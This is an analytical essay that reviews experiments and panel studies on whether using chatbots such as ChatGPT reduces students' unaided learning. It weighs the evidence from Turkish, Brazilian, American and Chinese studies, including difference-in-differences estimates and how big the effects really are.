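The content of the test is a more serious concern. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics, so a student's own preparation could have helped directly with only some of the 20 questions. Unless students also learned a good deal from their classmates' presentations, a difference of 0.68 SD across the whole test is surprisingly large for so little relevant study. The experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the figure.

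Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The experiment can't show this, because nobody took a test at the end of the two weeks. The paper's forgetting curves start at an assumed 100% for both groups. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped. In supervised computer rooms, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes each to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. One group could use AI and had ChatGPT open on the screen, while the other could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, again without help, they answered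 ten new questions and wrote a second essay.

On the immediate test, students in the control group got 56.3% right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD. On a longer test a week later, the control group got 49.5% and students who had been given access scored 5.1 points higher. This was also 0.27 SD, because scores were less spread out on that test. About two-thirds of the students with access used ChatGPT, so the gain per user on the immediate test was around 0.40 SD, assuming access had no effect on those who didn't use it.

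Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to, together with an AI grader, also rated the AI group's second essays 0.30 SD higher for style and clarity and 0.26 SD higher for relevance. Overall quality was rated 0.20 SD higher, which could be chance. The group's first essays, written with AI at hand, had only a small and uncertain advantage.

About 5% of the control group cheated on the first test, according to supervisors' notes and students' own admissions, and access to AI raised this rate by 12.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra cheating could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. It can't directly explain the gain a week later. The margins of error for both gains barely exclude zero, running from roughly 0.02 to 0.5 SD, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the estimate.

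Students who hadn't used AI in the experiment guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25 percentage points, about five times the measured effect.

### Why the effects have opposite signs

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results, because the margin of error lies entirely below zero at the Turkish school and entirely above zero at Middlebury. The experiments differed in several ways that could each have affected the outcome.

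| Experiment | What people did while they had AI | Time allowed | Unaided test | Effect, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Solved graded practice problems | Part of a 90-minute lesson | Same lesson | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Solved graded practice problems | Part of a 90-minute lesson | Same lesson | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved fractions for a flat fee | About 15 minutes in all | At once | −0.20 |
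| Shen and Tamkin | Finished coding tasks as fast as possible | Up to 35 minutes | At once | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | Prepared a presentation | Two weeks | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learned a topic and wrote an essay | Up to 35 minutes | At once, and after a week | +0.27 both times |

The effect on learning probably depends most on what the AI replaced. The Turkish exam had problems like the ones pupils had just practised, so a chatbot that solved the practice problems took away the practice they needed. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts. A student who let ChatGPT draft a paragraph missed some writing practice, but she could still read about gene editing and ask questions.

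Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The share spent reading and searching rose by only 4.4 percentage points from 44.5%, or about a minute and a half. A whole session raised the control group's scores by 1.02 SD, so even if all of that learning came from reading and searching, spending 10% more time on them would add about 0.1 SD. Unless chance inflated the benefit, most of it must have come from something else, such as ChatGPT's explanations.

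Time matters too. Students at Middlebury had nothing better to do for 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. In Brazil, where students could stop whenever they liked, the ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average and the control group for 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. (The adjusted figure is less trustworthy than the raw one, because AI itself changed how long people studied, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison among people who studied for equally long.)

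The Brazilian arrangement is more realistic for students doing homework. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this, and say that their results measure learning per unit of time and don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Students could learn more from an hour with AI than from an hour without it, but still learn less overall if they stop after half an hour.

Participants in the two studies also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury students knew that correct test answers would earn them tickets in a cash lottery. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish the coding tasks as quickly as they could, so copying the assistant's code was sensible. Those conditions resemble a busy office but not a course.

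Researchers most often attribute the mixed results to differences in how people use AI. Contractor and Reyes distinguish students who had ChatGPT explain things (augmentation) from those who had it do the work (automation). After a week, the estimated gain in test scores was 0.29 SD for augmentation and 0.19 SD for automation. This difference is in the direction the explanation predicts, but neither gain is significantly different from zero, and a difference of 0.1 SD between two small groups could easily be chance. The results for the first essays fit the explanation better, because automation was associated with a large improvement in quality while students had AI, but none of that improvement remained a week later.

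The programmers' results seem to support the same view. Those who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the control group, while those who had it write all their code averaged 39%. But these groups had only seven and four people. Shen and Tamkin sorted users into six groups, the smallest with two people, and those who asked only conceptual questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Of the 25 AI users whose screens were recorded, 21 asked for at least one explanation. The AI group still did much worse on average than the control group, so asking for explanations is evidently not enough if the assistant also writes the code.

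To test whether it matters how people use AI, researchers have to assign the type of use at random. Bastani and colleagues came closest by giving some classes a tutor that withheld answers. That tutor prevented nearly all the harm but produced no gain, despite much better practice scores. The result is encouraging for people who design school software, but less reassuring about pupils at home, who can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

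The students may also have differed. At Middlebury, a selective college, the students with the lowest grades gained only about 0.05 SD, while most others gained 0.2 to 0.3 SD. These subgroups were small, but if the pattern is real, the average gain at Middlebury would be a poor predictor of the gain at a typical school.

### Brain recordings and colonoscopies

Two of the studies most often cited as proof that AI erodes ability are much harder to interpret than the experiments above. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people while they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine, and eighteen wrote unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the scalp rose and fell together least. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session,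 in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had written unaided received it.

The fourth session is a withdrawal experiment, but it had about nine people in each group. The klementoninvesting newsletter post *Your brain on ChatGPT* reasonably calls the low number of participants a significant weakness even for the study's main comparison. A small sample is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for a single test score because recordings allow many more comparisons. A cap with 32 electrodes has 496 pairs, and researchers can examine each pair at several frequencies, so some comparisons will look striking by chance.

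An electroencephalogram (EEG) doesn't test ability, however large the sample. Lower connectivity while a chatbot writes the essay suggests that the person is doing less of the work, but it doesn't show that their ability has declined. When people later write without the chatbot, lower connectivity could still mean less effort, a different way of writing, or a task that has become easier with repetition. To find out whether people had become worse writers, researchers would have to compare the quality of their unaided essays with a fair baseline.

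The ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had just finished. This result is plausible even if their memory was unimpaired, since people rarely remember sentences they didn't write.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it arrived, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4%.

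This before-and-after comparison resembles a withdrawal experiment, but it had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. Other changes in the clinics could therefore have caused the drop. The patients might have been younger or healthier, the doctors might have been busier, or the doctors who were best at finding adenomas might have done a smaller share of the later examinations.

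A change in the mix of patients would have to be very large to explain the whole decline. Suppose doctors always find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. The overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% only if the share of older patients dropped from 67% to 37%. The researchers would have noticed that, and the decline remained after they adjusted for age and sex. Workload and differences between doctors are harder to rule out.

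Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing a green box around each suspicious spot may scan the screen less carefully when the boxes are missing. That would be a change in attention or habit, which a reminder might fix. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient either way, but a clinic needs to know the cause to decide whether to retrain its doctors or warn them when the AI is off. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some clinics to wait a year for the AI, and testing all the doctors on the same recorded examinations before and after.

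### The trouble with averaging the studies

The results are mixed, and the best-known meta-analysis can no longer be used as evidence. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning performance. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because discrepancies in the analysis had undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions (*Retraction Note*, Wang and Fan, 2026).

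The paper pooled 51 studies, according to Landymore's *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told Ars Technica that dozens of high-quality studies could not have been done in the time since ChatGPT's release. He added that the paper seemed to combine some very poor studies with others whose methods and participants were too different to compare.

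Combining tests taken with and without AI would have been misleading even if the arithmetic had been correct. Suppose ten studies let students keep ChatGPT during the final test and find a gain of 0.8 SD, and ten others take it away and find a loss of 0.1 SD. The average is a gain of 0.35 SD, which describes neither situation. A reader would conclude that ChatGPT helps people learn, when every study that tested unaided performance had found harm. Research on calculators had the same problem, so reviewers reported tests with and without the calculator separately.

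Newer meta-analyses use better statistics but still combine the same mixture of studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* uses a three-level model, which accounts for the fact that results from the same study are not independent. It found no significant difference in the effect of AI by subject, length of use, type of task or version of the model. These factors may still matter. When studies differ in many ways at once, comparing short ones with long ones, for example, is unlikely to detect a real difference. Bastani and colleagues found a clear difference between two versions of the same chatbot because they kept the school, the lessons and the exam the same.

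In a more careful comparison, Contractor and Reyes set their own results beside 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 SD. Random assignment makes each estimate more believable, but the average still depends on which kinds of AI researchers chose to test. Many of the gains came from systems designed to coach, such as a tutor that drew on the course textbook (0.34 SD) or chatbot sessions led by a teacher (0.21 to 0.26 SD). Many of the losses occurred where the AI could do the practice for pupils. Ten more trials of well-designed tutors would raise the average, even though the effect of ordinary chatbots on pupils would be the same.

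Evidence on retention is even more limited. Contractor and Reyes count two experiments besides their own that tested whether learning lasts, one after 24 hours and one after a week, and both found gains of 0.41 SD. They don't count Barcaui's experiment, which had the longest delay and found a large loss. Four experiments with different tasks and delays and opposite results are too few for a useful average.

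### A trial of general cognitive tasks

All of these trials tested particular skills or knowledge. Chen and Yu (2025), of Renmin University of China, registered a trial with a broader aim, *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*. They planned to recruit 600 people and let half of them use a language model for cognitive tasks such as problem-solving and writing short texts. The other half would do the same tasks without the model, on a website that limited how often they could switch to another window. The trial was due to finish on 30 June 2026, and its registry entry contains no results.

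The experiment can't show whether frequent reliance on AI affects people's independent cognitive performance, which is its registered question. The AI group does all its tasks with AI and never takes an unaided test, so the comparison will show how much a language model helps people while they have it. Chen and Yu also planned to ask people how often they use AI in daily life. They could compare heavy and light users within the group that works alone, but people choose their own daily habits, so that comparison would have the same self-selection problem as the other surveys.

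A second set of tasks that everyone did without AI would have turned the study into a withdrawal experiment at little extra cost. With 300 people in each group, it would have had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 SD, or 3.5 IQ points. A single session is very unlikely to change general abilities that much, so the experiment would most likely have detected no difference, regardless of any effect from years of use.

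## Panel studies of students who chose to use AI

Withdrawal experiments last hours or weeks, and the researchers decide who gets the chatbot. To find out what happens when teenagers use whatever AI they like for a year or two, researchers need panel data, which are repeated measurements of the same people or tasks. Two large studies from 2026 use panel data, one from schools in China and the other from an American mathematics website. Both conclude that students who could have AI do their practice for them learned less. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the strength of each study depends on its comparison group.

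### Comparing changes instead of scores

Difference-in-differences compares the change among people who adopt something with the change over the same period among people who do not. For example, if two groups of pupils take an exam before and after one group starts using AI, the method compares the change in one group's scores with the change in the other's.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
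| Pupils who start using AI | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Pupils who don't | 68 | 71 | +3 |

effect of AI = (66 − 70) − (71 − 68) = −7 marks

Comparing only the final scores would give a loss of 5 marks, because it doesn't account for the AI users' head start of 2. Measuring only the change in the AI users' marks would give a loss of 4, because it leaves out whatever raised the other group's marks by 3, such as an easier exam.

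The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without AI, the users' average would have changed by the same amount as the non-users'. If the users were losing interest in school and would have slipped from 70 to 68 anyway, AI lowered their average by only 2 marks, but the calculation still gives 7. Nobody can observe how the users' marks would have changed without AI, so researchers compare the two groups' marks from the months before adoption. If these moved together for a year, the assumption is easier to believe. But something else in a pupil's life can change in the same month that she starts using AI, and earlier marks won't show that.

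Adoption is usually staggered, meaning that people start at different times. This creates a problem for older versions of the method, which partly use early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. A pupil who started using AI in September may still be losing ground in January, when her classmate starts. Her continuing decline would make the classmate's decline look smaller. An estimator that Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021 avoids this by handling each starting month separately:

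effect in month *t* for pupils who started in month *g* = their change from month *g* − 1 to month *t*, minus the change among pupils who never started, over the same months

Researchers then average these effects across all the starting months.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this estimator to 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) at nine schools in one county in central China. The sample covered 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The local education bureau provided 30 months of exam marks and, in June 2025, surveyed the pupils about when they had first used generative AI. Before the survey, teachers told the pupils to check the registration dates in their apps. Reported use had grown from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%, and growth sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when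 the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

Pupils in the county submit homework through a website that records when they open an assignment and when they hand it in. Six to ten months after starting to use AI, their results had changed as follows, compared with pupils who never used it:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
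| Marks in monthly closed-book exams | −20% |

The percentages are relative to the average mark among pupils who hadn't started using AI. The fall in exam marks, equal to 1.4 standard deviations, built up over about six months and then levelled off. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the loss was 13%.

Most of the users seem to have let AI do their homework. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than nearly all non-users. They got high marks for homework and low marks in exams. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long.

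Pupils chose how long to work, and those who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot, so making all pupils spend an hour on each assignment might not protect them. The reduction in homework time also doesn't easily explain the whole drop in exam marks. Users saved two to three hours a week, only 5 to 6% of their total study time, yet their marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these pupils also outsourced smaller tasks during the week and learned less from lessons because they had skipped the practice.

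Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. We would expect this if AI caused the losses. However, pupils were asked about their weekly hours only once, at the end, and a pupil who has fallen behind has more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so falling behind may have led to the heavier use.

### Checks on the monthly exams

Before the users started using AI, their average marks differed by about 0.2% from those of pupils who never used it, and the two averages had moved together for ten months. The two groups also had similar family incomes and similar shares of boys and girls. This makes the comparison much better than in most surveys of AI users, where the groups may have already differed before any of them used AI.

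Pupils reported their own starting dates, some of which were more than two years in the past. Their marks didn't begin to fall before the reported month, as they should have if pupils tended to give dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the harm seem to build up slowly, but wouldn't change its eventual size.

Pupils may also hide their AI use. In an earlier study of 70 American undergraduates, published by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues in 2026, more than half of those who clearly relied on AI denied it. Hidden users in the Chinese "never" group would have made the measured harm too small. They should also have lowered that group's average homework time, but it stayed at about 64 minutes. Either these teenagers were unusually honest in a survey sent by their teachers, or the data are somehow cleaner than real-world data tend to be. Repeating the study in another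 county would help to settle this.

A sudden event might both push a pupil towards AI and lower her marks. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in a distant city. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events also happened before AI was common, so they should have caused similar falls among pupils who weren't using it. Only five pupils in the sample had marks that fell by 20% over six months without using AI. Family crises could therefore explain a small part of the average loss, but hardly most of it.

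Teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams, and might have made them easier as their classes got weaker. Strömberg and colleagues checked for this using county-wide exams, in which pupils from different schools answer the same questions. Users lost 23%, or 1.3 SD, on these exams, slightly more than on the monthly ones.

AI use could also affect classmates who don't use it, for example if users spend the time they save distracting them. Such a spillover would make non-users a less reliable comparison group. Strömberg and colleagues tested whether non-users' marks changed as more of their classmates took up AI, and found no significant relationship. They estimate that if the share of classmates using AI rose from zero to 100%, non-users' marks would fall by about 1%, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so any spillover is small compared with a loss of 20%.

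### The entrance exams

Grade 9 pupils take the Zhongkao, which determines the high schools they can attend, and grade 12 pupils take the Gaokao for university admission. These exams cover several years of material, and outside experts write and mark them for the whole province. The results matter a great deal to pupils, so a fall in scores is unlikely to come from boredom with the test.

| Effect in June 2025 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
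|---|---|---|
| All users, entrance exam | −7% | −7% |
| All users, regular exam | −14% | −11% |
| Users of two years or more, entrance exam | −24% | −18% |
| Users of two years or more, regular exam | −21% | −14% |

The average user lost about 7% on the entrance exams. The 18% and 24% losses apply only to those who had started at least two years earlier, when few pupils used AI. The essay *the 50 percent problem* presents those figures as falls in overall student performance, which makes the county's loss sound several times larger than the study found.

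According to Strömberg and colleagues, the loss takes longer to appear on the entrance exams because the exams include material that pupils learned before they used AI. This is plausible, since a pupil who started using DeepSeek in January 2025 and took the exam that June had already done two and a half years of homework herself.

The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker than that from the monthly exams because pupils take each entrance exam once, so there is no earlier trend to check. The "before" mark comes from a teacher's monthly exam, and a group that did better on teachers' exams than on provincial ones would appear to have declined. The best reassurance is that among grade 12 pupils, who had taken the Zhongkao in 2022, future AI users and non-users had scored almost exactly the same on it. A second analysis, which adjusted for earlier marks and family background, estimated an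 average loss of 5 to 6%.

The estimate that a small loss grows into a large one with longer AI use also compares different pupils, since nobody took the Gaokao after six months of use and again after two years. Pupils who ranked in the top third of their year before they used AI started using it two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third. The top third also lost more on the entrance exams (18% against 11%, among those who had used AI for two years or more). Some of the apparent effect of longer use could therefore reflect which pupils started first.

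The earliest starting dates raise a more serious doubt. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more had started by June 2023, two months before the release of Doubao, one of the most popular AI apps in the county. ChatGPT was available in mainland China only through a VPN, software that gets around the country's internet controls. One group of pupils reported starting in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Yet Strömberg and colleagues estimate that, by early 2023, pupils who had started the previous autumn had already lost about 25%.

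Very few teenagers in a county with a GDP of under $6,000 a head can have been using a language model for homework before ChatGPT was released. If these pupils misremembered and started later, their marks shouldn't have fallen that winter. If they meant an older app that looks up answers, the harm may be real but doesn't come from generative AI. Neither possibility affects the many pupils who started in 2024 and 2025. But the 18% and 24% figures rely on early starters, so they deserve much less confidence than the average of 7%.

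### Why 1.4 standard deviations overstates the loss

Demombynes calls a fall of 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" and contrasts it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a well-known study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. About half of this contrast comes from the choice of unit.

Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks across seven to nine subjects. A pupil who is strong in history and weak in physics gets an average near the middle, so average marks differ less between pupils than marks in any one subject. In this county, marks in a single subject have an SD of about 29% of the average mark, and the all-subject average has an SD of about 15%. The harm from AI doesn't cancel out, because it lowers marks in every subject. A fall of 20% is therefore 1.4 SD of the all-subject average but only about 0.7 SD of a typical single subject. In mathematics, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. Most other studies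 test one subject, so the single-subject figures are the right ones to compare with their results.

How much averaging shrinks the spread depends on the number of subjects, *n*, and the typical correlation between them, *r*. If all the subjects have the same SD,

SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

With eight subjects, the SD halves only if the correlation between subjects (*r*) is about 0.15. That is surprisingly low, because pupils who are good at physics are usually good at mathematics too. With a correlation of 0.6, the SD would shrink by only a fifth, and the same 20% loss would be about 0.85 SD. Some of the spread in single subjects may come from exam papers that were harder in some months than in others, which would lower the correlation. Henkel (2026) points out in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the study gives little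 insight into the quality of the exams, so it is difficult to tell whether this happened.

Percentages can also mislead. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20% loss is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found among Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot. But pupils without AI averaged only 32% on the Turkish exam, so a loss of 0.19 SD amounted to 17%. In SD, the loss in mathematics in China was more than four times as large. Six months of skipped homework could well do more harm than one lesson with a chatbot, so the two results don't conflict, but neither confirms the size of the other.

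### What should have happened to the county's average

With about 80% of the county's pupils using AI and losing an average of 13% on monthly exams, the county's average should have fallen by about 10% (80% × 13%). Strömberg and colleagues calculate the fall month by month and get 9.9% by June 2025. Their figure for the two school years before that is only 3.4%, which means much of the fall should have come within a single year.

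The same calculation for the entrance exams gives 78% × 7%, or about 5.5%.

| Exam | Implied fall in the county's average | In SD of the all-subject average | In SD of a typical single subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly exams | 9.9% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Entrance exams | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Falls of this size would be easy for outsiders to see in the county's entrance exam results. More than 4,000 of its pupils took each exam, so chance would typically move the average by less than 0.02 SD. If half of them used to beat a provincial cut-off mark, only about 36% would beat it after a fall of 0.36 SD, provided the rest of the province hadn't changed.

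The rest of the province probably had changed, because pupils elsewhere could download Doubao too. If performance fell equally in every county, this one would keep its place in the rankings. To detect such a fall, researchers would have to compare counties where many pupils use AI with counties where few do, or ordinary schools with schools that confiscate phones. Strömberg and colleagues didn't do this. They also scale entrance-exam marks so that pupils who had never used AI average 100 in 2025. This scale allows comparisons between users and non-users, but it can't show whether the county as a whole did worse than in earlier years.

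According to the study, nobody raised the alarm because each teacher sees only one subject, and it isn't rare for a single pupil's mark in one subject to drop by a fifth. That is true of individual pupils, but classes in the county have 50 to 60 pupils, and a teacher who marks all their papers would see the average exam mark fall by about a tenth while their homework improved. Many teachers would notice that, but they may have blamed the exam or quietly made the next one easier.

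A loose comparison with national trends also suggests that the Chinese estimate is too high, or at least that it doesn't apply everywhere. *The 50 percent problem* puts American learning losses after the pandemic at about 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading. The fall implied by the county's monthly exams, 0.34 SD in a typical subject, is larger than either. In PISA, reading scores fell by 0.14 SD across OECD countries between 2022 and 2025, and science scores hardly changed. If pupils in those countries had adopted AI as widely as these Chinese pupils and lost as much from it, scores should have dropped sharply in every subject.

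The difference could have innocent explanations. PISA tests general skills, while a monthly exam tests what the class has just covered, which is the material that missed homework would affect. Chinese pupils may also depend more on homework. The entrance exams imply a fall of 0.18 SD, which is much closer to the results from other countries.

The figures for long-term users can also be used to predict the entrance exam results of June 2027. Pupils who were in grades 7 and 10 in June 2025 will take the exams then, and those who were already using AI will have used it for at least two years. If about 80% of pupils score 18 to 24% lower because of AI use, the county's average will be 14 to 19% lower than it would have been without AI, or roughly half an SD in a typical subject. The true figure may well be smaller, because the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023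 to 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers may be adapting.

### Word problems and graph problems

The American study compares kinds of problems instead of kinds of pupils, so it doesn't need to know who used AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, the online mathematics platform, which more than four million students use each year. (McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS, employs four of the five researchers.)

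A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste the answer back within seconds. A graph problem takes more work, because she has to read a plot and then move points or lines on the screen. If students outsource their practice, word problems should be affected more. The comparison is another difference-in-differences, with problems in place of people:

effect = change on word problems − change on graph problems

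Anything that affects both kinds of problem equally, such as a weaker intake of students, drops out.

Rismanchian and colleagues first looked at 3.2 million records of how long students took to work through a topic. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell relative to time on graph problems by 26.9% among college students (margin of error 19 to 34%), 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Time on graph problems stayed about the same. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that older students went from spending about four minutes per word problem to less than three.

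The trends weren't quite parallel before ChatGPT. Students in the college courses had been taking longer on word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Allowing for this drift increases the estimate of the later fall to 35.8%, because the drift ran in the opposite direction. But the earlier pattern went up and down, so it's unclear whether the drift would have continued.

Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had simply become quicker at word problems. They used 12.2 million response times from the placement test that ALEKS provides to more than 400 American colleges, some of which supervise it. The time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests. It didn't change in supervised tests, where the margin of error was about 3% either way. If students had become quicker, they should have been quicker under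 supervision too, so AI is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

### What students remembered

Many students take the placement test, practise on ALEKS, and then retake the test. Rismanchian and colleagues used the second test to see what the students had retained. The software chooses most questions to suit each student, which could distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in thirty it assigns at random. That left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, given between 2020 and 2025.

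Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 80% of answers used to be correct, the odds were 4 to 1, and a 25% fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75% correct. The FutureEd article equates the 25% with a drop from 80% correct to about 60%, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60%.

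The odds ratio's margin of error is 0.56 to 0.98, where 1 means no change. A starting share of 80% correct answers could therefore have fallen to between 69% and just under 80%. Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" among the questions 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce an effect this large. It did in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. The effect is probably real, but far less certain than the change in study time.

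In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones, since a new curriculum or a weaker intake of students should have affected both.

The argument is strong evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall in supervised scores, because the two changes could have different causes. Word problems require reading, and teenagers' reading was getting worse for reasons that began before ChatGPT. Weaker readers would do worse on supervised word problems but no worse on graphs, and they could still use a chatbot to solve the word problems at home. The steady response times under supervision count somewhat against this explanation, since students evidently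 weren't rushing through the text, but a student can read at the usual speed and understand less.

A gradual decline in reading should have shown up before ChatGPT, and Rismanchian and colleagues found no earlier trend in the retention data. But those data begin only in mid-2020 and contain about 300 answers a quarter. If half of those answers were to word problems, the gap between the two kinds of problem would typically change by about 5 percentage points from one quarter to the next by chance alone, which is as large as the estimated effect. A modest earlier trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

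The study also can't link a student's copied homework to that student's wrong answers, because the records of study time come from ALEKS courses and the retention results come from the placement test, which different students took. Neither dataset shows whether a student was using AI.

### Why the ALEKS result is a relative loss

The 25% figure measures how far students' results on word problems fell relative to their results on graph problems. It doesn't measure how much mathematics they lost overall. Suppose AI makes students lose 10 marks on word problems and 4 on graph problems, perhaps because both need algebra that they no longer practise. The relative loss is then 6 marks. If students instead use the time they save to practise graphs and gain 3 marks there, the relative loss is 13. In the supervised tests, graph results were roughly flat, so the relative loss may be close to the absolute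 one. But graph results could also have stayed flat because better teaching offset a loss from AI.

The comparison becomes less reliable as AI improves, because it depends on graph problems being hard to outsource. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that this is changing, since newer models can read images and AI agents can control a web browser. A student could have such an agent drag the points on the graph for her. Suppose that in one year scores are 10 marks down on word problems and unaffected on graph problems, and that a few years later they are 12 down on word problems and 9 down on graph problems. The measured loss, which is the difference between the two, would shrink from 10 marks to 3, while students' combined loss would rise from 10 marks to 21. An analyst tracking only the measured loss would wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

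Mistakes in sorting the problems also usually make the estimate too small, because they mix graph problems with word problems and blur the difference between the two groups. A language model sorted most of the problems, and in a trial it agreed with a human expert on 86 of 100.

### School learning and basic abilities

Both studies found an effect in the same direction, and they have different weaknesses. The Chinese study relies on pupils' reports of their own AI use, which the ALEKS study doesn't use. In the ALEKS study, a decline in reading could look like an effect of AI, but in China a general decline in reading should have lowered non-users' marks as well. Many students who chose their own AI tools therefore probably learned less of what their schoolwork was meant to teach.

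The size of the loss is much less certain. An odds ratio of 0.75 is equivalent to about 0.16 SD. That is an average over all students, including those who never used AI, so it should be compared with the fall in the Chinese county's average, which was 0.18 SD in a typical subject on the entrance exams and 0.34 SD on the monthly exams. The close match with the entrance exams is partly luck, given the wide margin of error in the ALEKS result and the difference between the tests. Still, a population loss of 0.1 to 0.2 SD would fit both studies better than the headline figure of 1.4 SD.

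Neither study tested basic cognitive abilities with tasks such as repeating strings of digits or solving abstract puzzles. The exams mostly covered what schools had taught. Marks in China fell in every subject, which could reflect a decline in general ability or pupils not doing their homework. The differences between subjects seem to fit missed study better. Losses averaged 27% in the social sciences, where exams probably reward recent memorising, but only 9% in Chinese, which pupils have been reading and speaking all their lives.

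The ALEKS results support the same conclusion. A decline in reasoning or working memory should have made students worse at graph problems as well as word problems, but their graph results under supervision stayed roughly steady. However, the placement test is a crude measure of those abilities, and even the longest-standing users had used chatbots for only about three years. Neither study retested students after they had stopped using AI and made up the practice they had missed, so it isn't known how quickly they could recover.

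## How to design a study that could detect the change

The panel studies in China and the United States relied on existing exam and practice records. A purpose-built study could also test basic abilities and include adults of all ages. It would need a survey that tests a new sample of people of the same ages every two years, to measure the population's average. It would also need a panel that tests the same people repeatedly, to find out whose performance changed and whether AI contributed to the change.

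### Choosing the quantity to estimate

"The effect of AI on thinking" is too vague to estimate. Researchers have to specify the people, the kind and amount of AI use, the alternative to it, the test and the length of time. For example, they could take pupils who let AI draft most of their schoolwork from age 12, and ask how much better or worse those pupils write unaided at 18 than if they had done their own drafting. A panel with a good comparison group can estimate that. A repeated survey can measure how the average unaided writing score of all 18-year-olds changes between 2027 and 2035, whatever the cause.

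Many people want to know how the 18-year-olds of 2035 would have scored if nobody had invented chatbots. Comparing users with non-users can't answer this, because AI may affect non-users too. Researchers can partly answer it by comparing the survey's estimate of the fall in average scores with the panel's estimate of the loss per user. Suppose the average falls by 0.10 SD, 80% of pupils draft with AI, and the panel shows a loss of 0.05 SD per user. Drafting with AI then accounts for 0.04 SD of the fall (80% of 0.05). The other 0.06 SD has other causes, which might include AI's effects on schools.

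### Testing new people and the same people again

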